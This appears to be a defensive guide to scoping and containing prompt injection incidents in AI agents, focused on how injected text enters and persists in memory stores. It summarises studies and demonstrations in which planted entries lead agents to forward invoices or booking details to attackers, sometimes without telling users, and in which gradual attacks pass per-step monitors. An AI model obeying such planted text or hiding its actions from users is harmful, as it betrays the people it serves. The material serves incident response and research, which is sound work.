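# Containing and scoping a prompt injection incident: searching every store the compromised turn could write to

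## Prompt injection, what agents store, and the steps of incident response

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker gets text into the model's input, and the model follows that text instead of its developer's or user's instructions. In a plain chatbot, the result is a bad answer. An agent can also send email, change files and save notes, so it may carry out the attacker's instructions and leave behind text that it will read again later. Handling such an incident requires some knowledge of how agents work and how security teams respond to break-ins.

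### Agents, turns and sessions

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and some discretion over their use. A tool may be a web search, a mailbox, a program that runs commands, or a folder in which the agent can write. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them, and some run with little or no human oversight.

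An agent works in turns. In each turn it receives input, reasons, calls tools if needed, and replies. A session is a series of turns that share one context window, which is the text the model can process at once. The window has a size limit, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). It holds all the information available to the model beyond what it learned in training: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, and the pages and files its tools have fetched. When the session ends, the window is gone and the model itself has not changed. The next session starts with no trace of the last one unless software has saved text and loads it into the new window.

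### Why text can redirect a model

In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the model's context as $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, where $s$ is the developer's system prompt, $u$ is the user's message, and $d$ is a set of data segments: retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages, and the contents of memory. The model is supposed to obey $s$ and $u$ and treat $d$ as material to work on. A prompt injection puts attacker text into $u$ or a segment of $d$, worded so that the model treats it as an authoritative instruction.

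This division is clear on the developer's diagram but weak inside the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing the two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the input to the database in a form it can never interpret as a command. Language models have no equivalent. A model takes in one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from quoted text.

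Developers try to mark the boundary with role tags, which label each stretch of a model's input as system prompt, user message, tool output and so on. A tool-output tag is meant to mark content that the model should use but never obey. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models follow these tags. They wrapped identical text in different role tags and trained classifiers to recover the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the text was identical, the classifiers could learn only the tag's effect on the model. On injected text, the classifiers identified the role that the text imitated rather than the role on its tag, so a line on a web page that sounded like the user was classified as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% of the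 time where it was highest.

If the weakness lies that deep, a patch is unlikely to remove it. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement in the field that defenders can contain it but not solve it. They also cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. A person browsing would rarely encounter one, but a fleet of agents that read the web all day would encounter them much more often. An organisation that runs agents should expect to handle an injection sooner or later, however good its filters are.

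### Direct and indirect injection

David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line of text in their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter doesn't see the line, but the model reads it with the rest of the CV and approves the candidate. This is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later process. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, for example if the same candidate typed the instruction into a chat with the screening system.

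After a direct injection, a responder first investigates the account that submitted the prompt. After an indirect injection, the user is a victim, and the responder first looks for the document, email or web page that carried the injection, which other people's agents may also have read. NIST calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" when it makes an agent take harmful actions its operators never intended.

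Prompt injection is also easy to confuse with jailbreaking, in which somebody tries to get a model to produce content that its safety training taught it to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis say that a jailbreak overrides the model's own training, while an injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user. The hidden line in the CV is an injection even though it contains no request that a model would normally refuse.

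"Confirmed" can mean that an injection was present or that an attack succeeded, which *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) treats as distinct events. A detector may correctly flag a hidden instruction that the model read and ignored. But an agent that declines the visible request can still copy the attacker's text, or a paraphrase of it, into something it saves, so the lack of visible wrongdoing is not enough reason to close the ticket. The term *compromised turn* therefore covers any turn in which injected text was in the model's context and may have influenced what the agent did or wrote, even without proof that the model obeyed it.

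### Why agents keep text between sessions

Agents save text because their work doesn't fit into one context window. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, builds an agent that compares animals used in research on ageing. The agent's eight source documents come to about 329,000 tokens, and the job runs over several sessions. If the agent learns in the first session that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate, it should build on that finding in the second session instead of rediscovering it. A model also gets worse at recalling what is in its context window long before the window is full, so the agent takes notes. Other agents save a user's preferences or a record of which approach worked last time.

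A store is any place that keeps text after the session ends and that a later session may read. A memory entry is one saved item in an agent's memory. It can be as simple as a file. For example, Anthropic's memory tool lets its Claude models create, read, update and delete files in a dedicated directory outside the context window.

When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, software has the model write a running summary and then continues from it, a process called compaction. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Compaction*, gives a default threshold of 150,000 tokens. Past that point, the model writes a summary, and later requests drop everything before it. Under the default instruction, the summary should include anything helpful to the task, including its state, the next steps and what the model has learned. The instruction does not require the model to separate the user's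 words from those of a web page. Compaction draws on the whole transcript, including tool results and earlier summaries, so an injected line in a tool result is part of the material being summarised, even if the model never acted on it.

Stored text returns to the context window through retrieval, in which software selects text that seems relevant to a query and inserts it. The software often draws on a document index, a searchable collection of passages from files, tickets, web pages or past conversations. The retrieved passage joins the same flat stream of text as everything else in the context window, and the model has to infer which parts carry authority.

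Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, define a memory system as a triple $\mathcal{M} = (S, W, R)$. Here $S$ is the store, $W$ is a write function that turns the current context into a memory update, and $R$ is a retrieval function that takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. An attacker can reach the store through $W$, since the context contains whatever the agent has been reading. The attacker needs no password for the store because the agent writes to it.

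An agent can write to memory without being asked. Dash and colleagues count four triggers for a memory write. The first is an explicit instruction to remember something. The second is a standing policy in the system prompt, which may tell the agent to save whatever seems important, leaving the choice to the model's judgement. The third is compaction, which may put its summary into long-term memory when the context window fills up or the session ends. The fourth is the end of a task, when some agents save what they did as a reusable procedure to follow the next time a similar task comes up. Only the first looks like a command to save, so a responder who searches the transcript for such commands will miss the other three.

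Much of the danger comes from agents giving stored memory more authority than it should have. Drawing on several vendors' documents, Damianakis and Psounis place memory that an agent extracts automatically in the lowest tier of authority, level with web pages and uploaded files. The model should use such memory as information and never follow it as instructions. In the systems that Dash and colleagues describe, however, the agent retrieves entries without checking where they came from and treats them as trusted knowledge, so text from a stranger's web page can come back as the agent's own note. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism for tracking provenance, the record of which inputs and earlier entries an entry was made from.

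### The steps of incident response

Security teams already have a general standard for handling break-ins, NIST Special Publication 800-61, Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It groups the work under three functions, Detect, Respond and Recover, and lets organisations choose their own life cycle. For an injection incident, it helps to split the work into six steps. Suppose that the hidden line in the CV won an interview and also led the recruiter's agent to save a note saying that applicants from one staffing agency need no further checks.

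1. Detection. Somebody notices the odd approval, or a monitor flags the CV. Analysts then decide whether the event meets the organisation's criteria for an incident.
2. Containment, which means preventing the incident from expanding. Here the first thing to stop is the agent's ability to write to memory.
3. Scoping. Responders estimate how far the incident reaches and keep refining the estimate. They look for the note, for anything made from it, and for other agents that read the same CV.
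4. Eradication. Responders remove what the attacker left behind and close the way in. Deleting the CV closes the way in and leaves the note where it is.
5. Recovery. The team restores systems to normal operation, often from clean backups, and confirms that they work. Nelson and colleagues tell responders to check a backup for signs of compromise before they use it. A copy of the agent's memory from the day after the attack would bring the note back.
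6. Closure. The team declares the end of the incident against set criteria and writes up what happened.

The numbered steps are not strictly sequential. The standard has no separate scoping step. It puts the first estimate of scope under Detect and the fuller estimate of the incident's magnitude under Respond. Scoping starts with the first alert and continues alongside the other work, and a late discovery can send the team back to containment. Nelson and colleagues recall that when the previous edition came out in 2012, responders usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

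*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adapts the standard to AI systems. Its summary plan is meant for a broad range of AI incidents. For containment it suggests disabling tools or going back to an earlier model, and for eradication and recovery it lists retraining or patching models, cleansing data and replacing keys. Disabling the hiring agent's tools would help, but going back to an earlier model would not, because the attack did not change the model and the earlier version would retrieve the same note. The framework's separate playbooks for attacks on memory are more relevant to an injection that may have written to memory.

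Scoping and eradication involve two more terms, blast radius and foothold. The blast radius of an injection is the full set of stores, sessions, users, agents and outside systems that the compromised turn may have affected. CoSAI makes it one of the criteria for deciding how urgently to treat an incident, and Microsoft, in an account of how it protects its own assistants' memory, warns that memory enlarges it. In the hiring case, the blast radius includes every recruiter whose agent can retrieve the note. A foothold is planted content that remains in a store and can influence later sessions without further action by the attacker. The note is a foothold because the staffing agency's applicants would go on skipping their checks even if the candidate did nothing more.

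Incident responders have long had to deal with attackers who keep their access through hidden programs and stolen accounts. Nelson and colleagues tell responders to look for evidence of persistence on both known and potential targets. A team that skips this search, or does it superficially, may let the incident continue indefinitely without anyone noticing. An agent's stores are harder to search than a disk full of programs, because a planted note is ordinary prose among thousands of other notes, and the agent may have written it in its own words. Once a team has confirmed an injection, what must it check beyond the session where it found the injection?

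## Why ending the session does not end the incident

The team must check whatever the agent saved while the injected text was in its context, and whatever later sessions made from those entries. Closing the session clears the context window but leaves the stores unchanged, and the next session reads from them. Several groups measured this sequence during 2026, and their figures vary widely, partly because they measured different things and partly because systems differ.

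### How one tool result becomes a lasting instruction

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the process with two equations. Let $\tau_t$ be the record of session $t$: the user's request $x_t$, the agent's actions, the results its tools returned, and its final reply. Let $M_t$ be the contents of memory after that session. Then

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t).$$

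The function $U$ covers everything the memory software does when a session ends, such as extracting facts, merging entries and linking them. The function $\rho$ is retrieval, and its result $c_t$ goes into the new context window.

The attacker controls only one tool result $o$ in one session $t_0$, and adds text $p$ to it. That result is part of $\tau_{t_0}$, which is an input to $U$, so $p$ can end up in $M_{t_0}$ and from there in the context of any later session.

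Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an email which falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. It might play out like this:

1. In session 1, the user asks for a summary of the morning's email. The mail tool returns the attacker's message with the rest. The agent writes a normal summary and forwards nothing.
2. When the session ends, the memory software saves an entry saying that the user wants invoices copied to this address. The entry reads like a preference that the user expressed, and it doesn't mention the email.
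3. In session 2, the user asks about a meeting. Retrieval finds nothing relevant in the entry and leaves it where it is.
4. In session 3, the user asks the agent to send an invoice. Retrieval returns the entry, and the agent copies the invoice to the attacker.
5. When session 3 ends, its record includes an email to the attacker's address. The memory software saves a new note saying that the agent sent the invoice to the client and to the usual copy address.

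Memory now holds two entries that point to the attacker. If someone deletes the first, the agent may still treat the second as a precedent.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues call it persistence when a later session retrieves an entry that the software created or changed at the end of the injected session. They call it propagation when later sessions write the planted content into new entries or previously harmless ones. In the example, session 3 shows persistence, and the note saved in step 5 shows propagation.

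An attacker can also design text to propagate. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested an agent whose memory keeps only the most recent text. Ordinary injections disappeared once newer text pushed them out. Another injection sent the agent back to the attacker's web page in every session, which put a fresh copy in memory each time. That injection was still in memory after more than 20 rounds, so a team can't assume that old entries will age out by themselves.

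The same attack on a searchable memory is less convincing because it used 300 rounds of exposure and filled the database with copies of the planted text. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) object in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that simple deduplication in the memory system would stop it.

### Storage, retrieval and later behaviour

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues built 155 trajectories to measure how often the whole sequence occurs. A trajectory is a series of ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments. Each task runs in its own session with a fresh context window, and only memory and the state of the simulated applications carry over. The researchers put the attacker's text into one tool result, normally in the first session, and then let the agent continue. The attacker's goals were small actions that software could check, such as sending a particular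 email or paying $10 into a particular account.

They repeated this with five open-source memory systems:

- A-MEM saves each session as a note and links it to related notes.
- Graphiti builds a graph of entities and the relations between them.
- Letta keeps a small core memory that the agent always sees, plus archives that it can search.
- Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from the session.
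- Memora stores facts with links back to the sessions they came from.

In the 93 single-environment trajectories run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, four of the memory systems stored a plainly worded injection in at least about 98% of runs, and Mem0 stored it in 61%. An attacker needs no special skill to get text into memory when the software saves the whole session. Later sessions retrieved the text in 33% of cases on Graphiti and 90% on A-MEM, and the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks.

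The researchers then had another model rewrite the text over several rounds, using a description of each memory system and feedback from separate practice tasks. This optimised text gave the following results on the same 93 trajectories:

| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Runs where the attack succeeded in the injected session | Later sessions that retrieved the text | Later sessions where the attack succeeded | Runs with at least one such later session |
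|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 19.4% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 4.3% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 25.8% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 9.7% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 24.7% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

The Graphiti row matters most to a responder. The agent carried out the attack in the injected session in only 4 of the 93 runs. But Graphiti stored the text in all 93, and in 28 of them the agent carried out the attack in a later session. In at least 24 runs, therefore, the attack apparently failed in the first session and succeeded later. A responder who closed every ticket where the agent did nothing harmful in the injected session would have closed 89 tickets, at least 24 of them by mistake. On A-MEM, the same arithmetic gives at least 48 runs where the attack succeeded only in a later session.

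This comparison calls for some caution. A run has one injected session and many later ones, so the later sessions have more chances to go wrong, although on Graphiti the rate per session was also higher in the later sessions, at 9.3%. An AI judge decided whether memory contained the text, and it counted rewritten versions and fragments as well as exact copies.

The result also depends on the model. With GPT-5.4-mini on Graphiti, the same text succeeded immediately in 51% of runs and later in only 2%. On A-MEM and Memora, however, it succeeded in more runs later than in the injected session with all four models tested. Harmless behaviour in the injected session is therefore weak evidence about what the agent saved.

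A memory system's query results can also differ from what it stores. Graphiti keeps the full text of a session but answers queries with extracted relations. In one banking run, its store held the injected text word for word, but the query results omitted it. Memora, by contrast, can retrieve the attacker's text even when a search returns only harmless facts, because the software then follows a link from one of those facts to the session that contains the text.

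The attacker's content propagated in all five systems. Of the sessions that retrieved optimised text, 37% (Graphiti) to 63% (A-MEM) retrieved at least one entry that a later session had written or altered. Most of these sessions also retrieved an original entry. If someone had deleted the originals, many of the sessions would probably still have received the attacker's content. The benchmark may understate the problem for agents that save their entire context, because its software leaves retrieved memories out of the record it saves. Such agents would copy old entries forward more readily.

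### From a stored entry to a consequence

The later tasks in MemoryDojo are the next ones in the trajectory, and many are unrelated to the planted text. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs each planted item with a later task that it could naturally affect. In one example, an attacker places a payment procedure, marked as valid until June 30, in a supplier's PDF. The agent saves the payment details but drops the date. In July it processes an invoice and sends the money to an obsolete account.

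The benchmark has 310 cases from 48 everyday settings. Chen and colleagues ran each case once on each of 24 combinations of two agent frameworks, four memory systems and three language models. They counted a consequence only if a simulated outside service, such as a mail server, had recorded it, and did not rely on the agent's own statement that it had done something.

Averaged over the configurations, the cases thinned out as follows:

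| Stage reached | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| The memory system accepted a write | 91.1% |
| The malicious content persisted in memory | 84.2% |
| A later session recalled it | 76.1% |
| The agent adopted it | 53.7% |
| The intended consequence followed | 50.3% |

The largest drop comes at adoption, when the agent has the entry in its context and does not go along with it. Storage and recall filtered out comparatively little. For an incident team, this means that an attack which stops at adoption leaves its entry in memory, where another request or a different model may have a different outcome. (A further stage tested repair, which succeeded in 56.1% of the poisoned cases.)

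The full attack's success rate ranged from 34% to 65% across configurations. Replacing the agent's built-in memory with Mem0 lowered the rate for all three models under the OpenClaw framework, but raised it from 35% to 49% for the MiniMax-M3 model under the Hermes framework. Chen and colleagues conclude that no memory system is consistently safer.

These figures apply only when the malicious content has already reached the agent and the later task contains cues meant to bring it up. The 50.3% is therefore an estimate of what happens when a relevant request arrives, and it should be higher than the rate across all later tasks. Scoring also adds some error, because the judge model agreed with two human annotators on about 91% of a sample of 500 records.

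*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found similar susceptibility in ten agents without defences. Poisoned memory shifted their responses towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Content from tool results or other agents did more damage than content from user input. This makes indirect injection a particular concern, because the attacker's text usually arrives through a tool.

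### Entries that wait for the right request

The invoice entry did nothing in session 2 because the user asked about a meeting. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of delay depends on the topic. It tested an attack in which a document leads an assistant to save a false fact about its user, using 700 pairs of documents and false memories on six models.

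When models controlled their own memory tool, some saved false memories far more often than others. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about conversation, such as the user's preferences or beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of these, and only 6.5% of the false memories meant to steer an agent's actions.

To test the later stages, the researchers placed false memories among harmless ones and opened new conversations without the original document. Half of the new requests were on a topic related to the false memory. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve, and it retrieved the false memory for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones.

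With related requests, the estimated success rate of the whole attack ranged from 41% to 74% for conversational behaviour and from 3% to 66% for agent actions, depending on the model. With unrelated requests, no estimate exceeded 5%.

Normal-looking sessions after an injection are little evidence that the assistant's memory is clean. If the assistant retrieves only the memories relevant to a conversation, it may never load a planted entry about invoices during a hundred sessions about travel. Other assistants load every stored memory into every conversation, so only the model's own judgement can keep the entry from affecting the reply.

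A model can also appear to resist a planted entry when it has had no occasion to act on it. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, planted a rule that outgoing email must also go to an outside address, ran two unrelated sessions, and then asked the agent to draft a status email. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing in 40 runs each, but they had hardly sent any email because the request was only for a draft. When Leong supplied the content and asked the agents to send it, GPT-5.4 leaked the document in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20.

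The tools were simulated, and retrieval was easy because the collection held only three documents. Even so, the follow-up is a good reason to distrust a test that gives the agent a slightly different request from the one that would trigger the planted entry.

A prompt injection can plant a false memory that affects later sessions, and the user may not notice. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes a tool that writes emails to do this to personal assistants. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant saved the false memory, left it out of its visible reply, and was influenced by it in a later session. Across 56 test cases, attacks succeeded in 87.5% of background runs against the OpenClaw agent with GPT-5.4. The false memory was saved in files that load at the start of every session, so no related request was needed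 to retrieve it. The tests began with the email already in the inbox, so they don't show how many of these emails a spam filter would stop.

Monitoring each action separately has a similar weakness. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a University of Calgary study of 2,614 simulated attacks. Some attacks, including those that gradually shifted the agent's behaviour, could pass checks on individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions.

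### Evidence that the effect is weaker in practice

Many of these experiments start with an empty or nearly empty memory, which is unusual for an agent in daily use. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the difference directly. They took the 31 trajectories that mix all four environments and first loaded the agent's memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation. The tasks and the optimised attack text stayed the same:

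| Memory system | Later tasks where the attack succeeded: empty start | Later tasks: after about 50 sessions | Runs with at least one success: empty start | Runs: after about 50 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2% | 4.7% | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 0% | 37.9% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60.5% | 45.2% |

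The attack became less effective on every system and stopped working on Letta. Planted text now had to compete with many other entries for a place in the retrieved context. The researchers suggest that existing memories also affected what Letta promoted to core memory.

These results should lower estimates of the danger from a single later task, but the risk adds up over many tasks. The trajectories average about 22 tasks, and on Memora a 5.3% success rate per task meant that the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

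The injected text also remained in the stores. Letta still contained it after the injected session in 96% of runs, but only 8% of later sessions retrieved it. A responder who checked just the agent's behaviour would have concluded that Letta's memory was clean.

A smaller experiment, reported in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested an agent that answers questions about hospital records. The attacker, an ordinary user, tries to make the agent return one patient's data when someone asks about another. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts when the agent's memory was empty, but in less than 7% when it held six legitimate memories, two of them about the same patient. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 53% to zero.

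The test involved one pair of patients and two older models, and the agent chose memories by comparing spelling rather than meaning. Still, the test shows how much the starting conditions matter. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* cites this work as a reason to doubt the high success rates that an earlier study of the same attack reported.

Some memory software also loses the attacker's text while processing it. Mem0 stored the text in fewer than half of the runs that mixed environments, probably because the model that extracts facts left it out. In experiments by Yang, He and colleagues, an agent that kept its raw history carried out the attack in about 77% of later rounds, compared with between 3% and 15% for agents that condensed their history into lessons.

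The figures for Mem0 are a reason not to rely on either effect without testing it. When two other models did the extraction, Mem0 stored the text in more than 90% of MemoryDojo runs within one environment. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it retained the malicious content in 67% to 96% of cases.

### How widely attackers use the technique

Practitioners disagree about how urgent the threat of memory poisoning is. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that attackers are not yet using it widely. He adds that most demonstrations come from researchers and that organisations have time to prepare.

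Companies have used a mild form of memory poisoning for commercial ends. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 real businesses. Most were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page, and included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many assistants' memories changed. It says that effectiveness varied by product and over time, and that some previously reported behaviours no longer worked.

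At least one criminal campaign has used a related method. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) describes more than 34 malicious software packages that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The packages also planted altered instruction files for AI coding assistants to read. Whether this is memory poisoning depends on the definition, but responders should treat these files as stores because later sessions read them.

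Kasabji may well be right that few criminals plant false memories, even though marketers and some thieves already use simpler versions of the technique. The disagreement matters mostly to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

### Applying laboratory rates to a real system

For a team with a confirmed injection, the question of how common such attacks are has lost most of its force. The chance that an attacker's text causes harm through memory is roughly a product of four terms:

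$$P(\text{exposed}) \times P(\text{stored} \mid \text{exposed}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

Laboratory studies set the first term to 1 by giving the agent the text directly. Critics reasonably point out that the term's value in practice may be tiny. After a confirmed injection, however, it is 1 for that session, so the laboratory figures for the other three terms become more relevant.

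The rates measured in these studies still don't carry over to other agents. Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 saved nearly all the false memories under a set-up modelled on OpenAI's products, and fewer under set-ups modelled on its competitors' products. The set-ups used the same model but presented documents and the memory tool differently. Dash and colleagues found that agents which write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit. A team whose agent saves a lot and loads it all into every session should expect worse results than one whose agent saves little.

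The results also depend on the attacker's text. Many of the highest figures come from text that researchers had refined to target memory, while a real injection may not have been written to do so. Such an injection can still enter memory if the software saves whole sessions, as the results for plainly worded text on A-MEM show, but the agent may be less likely to act on it later.

Even a planted entry that rarely takes effect can do so repeatedly if the agent handles many tasks. Suppose an entry affects 1.5% of later tasks, the figure for Graphiti after 50 earlier sessions. An agent that handles 200 tasks a week would carry out the attacker's instruction about three times in the first week. The number could be lower, since the effect faded over later sessions on most of the systems, or zero if users never raise the topic.

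A team would need to test its own configuration to get a better estimate, and even a good estimate wouldn't show whether this particular turn left something behind. The team can find that out by searching the stores, provided later sessions haven't already altered or copied the entries.

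## Stopping further writes and preserving the evidence

The first step is to stop all writes to the agent's stores, because later sessions can alter or copy planted entries for as long as the agent keeps running. Closing the session where the injection turned up is a mistake on some agents, because their software saves memory when a session closes and would write the attacker's text to the store.

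### The order of the first actions

Suppose an analyst has confirmed an injection in a session that is still open. The team should act in this order:

1. Block writes to every store the agent can change. This is quick and destroys nothing, and a timer may already be counting down to the next memory write. The team should set the block in the store's permissions or the memory software's settings, because a model may ignore an instruction to stop saving things.
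2. Pause background jobs, including memory extraction, indexing, scheduled tasks and any sub-agents. They may run under their own accounts, in which case a block on the agent's memory tool won't stop them. Jobs that delete old entries or logs also need pausing, since they destroy evidence.
3. Copy the stores and logs, starting with whatever will disappear soonest, which is usually the open session's context. Copies made while jobs are still writing may contradict each other.
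4. Restrict the agent's tools and revoke any credentials that the incident may have exposed. Revoking a login can crash the session and lose its context, which is why the copying comes first.
5. End the session, then check the stores again after the longest write delay has passed.

If the agent is still sending, deleting or paying for things, step 4 comes first. Microsoft advises containing an AI incident before investigating it, and aims to reduce active harm within the first hour. AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a short independent playbook, recommends revoking credentials at the outside service before touching the agent. This stops the agent from acting through those accounts but preserves its context. The playbook draws on public incident records and nobody has yet tested it in a live incident, but its reasoning on this point is sound. Revoking an email login doesn't protect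 the agent's memory, because the memory software can usually save an entry without that login.

The same playbook advises suspending a process instead of killing it, since killing it destroys the context window. If the agent is hosted, suspending a local program may not stop the provider's idle timer. AI Investigations also warns against asking the agent why it did something, because the model may invent an answer. Asking also adds a turn to the session, and the memory software may save that turn.

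Published advice from Akto, a security vendor, wrongly lists ending active sessions before preserving context and memory. If an agent saves at the end of a session, that order could store the planted text and lose the conversation it came from.

### When closing a session writes the planted text

Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes an attack that depends on this kind of write. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for running agents. The assistant could book trips and read web pages, and kept a separate memory for each user. In the demonstration, a user asked it to read a page about national parks that contained hidden instructions. The assistant answered normally. The researchers had aimed the hidden text at a separate model call that summarises the session for memory.

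Bedrock makes that call when the session ends. According to the AWS documentation page *Retain conversational context across multiple sessions using memory*, this happens when the application sends a request with the current session's ID and `endSession` set to true, or when the configured idle timeout runs out. Bedrock then produces the summary in the background, which can take several minutes to appear, according to AWS's *View memory sessions*.

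The attack therefore unfolded as follows:

1. While the first session was open, the hidden text was in the conversation but not yet in long-term memory.
2. When the session ended, the summarising model received the whole conversation, including the web page. It copied the attacker's instructions into the summary under an invented topic.
3. Several days later, the user returned to book a trip. Bedrock loaded the summary into the assistant's system instructions. The assistant made the booking and also sent its details to the attacker's server, without telling the user.

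If a responder had spotted the hidden text during step 1 and closed the session as a precaution, that would have triggered the write in step 2. If the responder had then checked memory immediately, it might have looked clean because Bedrock was still generating the summary.

Leaving the session alone would not have helped, since the timeout has the same effect. When a session expires, Bedrock also deletes the data from before the timeout, according to AWS's documentation for *idleSessionTtlInSeconds*. A team that left the session overnight and had not kept logs could end up with a poisoned summary and no conversation to compare it with.

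On Bedrock, the team should copy the conversation and existing memory before the timeout and keep any new summary out of later sessions. Bedrock loads summaries by a memory ID that the application supplies, so the application can give the affected user a new ID while the team examines the old memory. Developers can also supply their own code to process the summary. A team could write code that discards it, but would need to test that code before an incident.

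Unit 42 demonstrated the attack without measuring how often it succeeds, and left Bedrock's optional protection against prompt attacks switched off. Amazon considers the problem easy to mitigate with this protection. The protection may keep hostile text out of the conversation, but it doesn't change when Bedrock writes the summary. AWS has since renamed the product Agents Classic and closed it to new customers, though existing customers can still use it.

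In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar classes an injection that exists only in the context window as the least severe kind and says it ends with the session. That is true only if the software saves nothing when the session ends, so a responder can't safely put an injection in this class until any pending writes have finished.

### Other systems write at different times

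Leaving a session idle triggers a write on some agents and delays it on others. In Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service, each reply schedules a memory update that finishes only after a period of inactivity, according to *Create and use memory in Foundry Agent Service (preview)*. The default period is five minutes, and a new update request restarts the timer, according to Microsoft's developer reference. A responder who stops to think for five minutes may let the write through. Amazon's newer AgentCore service can also start memory processing after an idle period, which AWS's *TimeBasedTriggerInput* limits to between 10 and 3,000 seconds.

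According to OpenClaw's *Bundled hooks*, an optional component of this open-source personal assistant saves recent messages to memory when someone types the command for a new or reset session. It also saves them when a session has expired, but it checks for expiry only when the next message arrives. An idle session therefore writes nothing through this component, but resetting a session to clear a bad conversation saves part of that conversation. The saved file omits tool messages, so it won't contain the attacker's original email or web page, but it may contain a reply in which the agent repeated it.

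Delays can also last for hours. OpenAI's *Memories* explains that the coding agent Codex updates memory in the background after a conversation has been idle long enough, and *Codex CLI Memories* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the default wait as six hours. A model first summarises the conversation into a database, and a later step merges accumulated summaries into the files that future sessions use. An analyst who checks only those files soon after the incident could miss text that is already in the database or in a conversation that has not yet been summarised.

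Some systems can write to memory before a session ends. Microsoft (2026) describes a memory component for its Agent Framework that starts extraction after every run. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* lets developers trigger memory generation after every turn or every session. If a system writes after every turn, the planted text may be in memory before anyone notices the injection. Blocking writes then prevents later copies and changes, but not the original entry.

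A team can test its write block by running a harmless session, ending it, and waiting longer than the usual delay before a write. If a new entry appears, something is still writing to the store.

### How much of the agent to disable

A team can contain the incident at four levels:

| Level | What it stops | What it still allows | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agent off | New turns and tool calls by that agent | Separate background jobs, and other agents that use the same stores | Every user loses the service, and unfinished work may break |
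| Memory read-only | New entries and changes to existing ones | Planted entries still enter new sessions, where the agent may act on them | The agent can't learn or save progress on long jobs |
| Memory reads also disabled | Stored memories entering new sessions | Open sessions keep what they have loaded, and other stores may still supply planted text | Users lose saved preferences, and long jobs lose their notes |
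| One user's or segment's memory quarantined | Reads and writes for that user or segment | Planted text in shared stores or other users' memories | Little, if the team has chosen the right segment |

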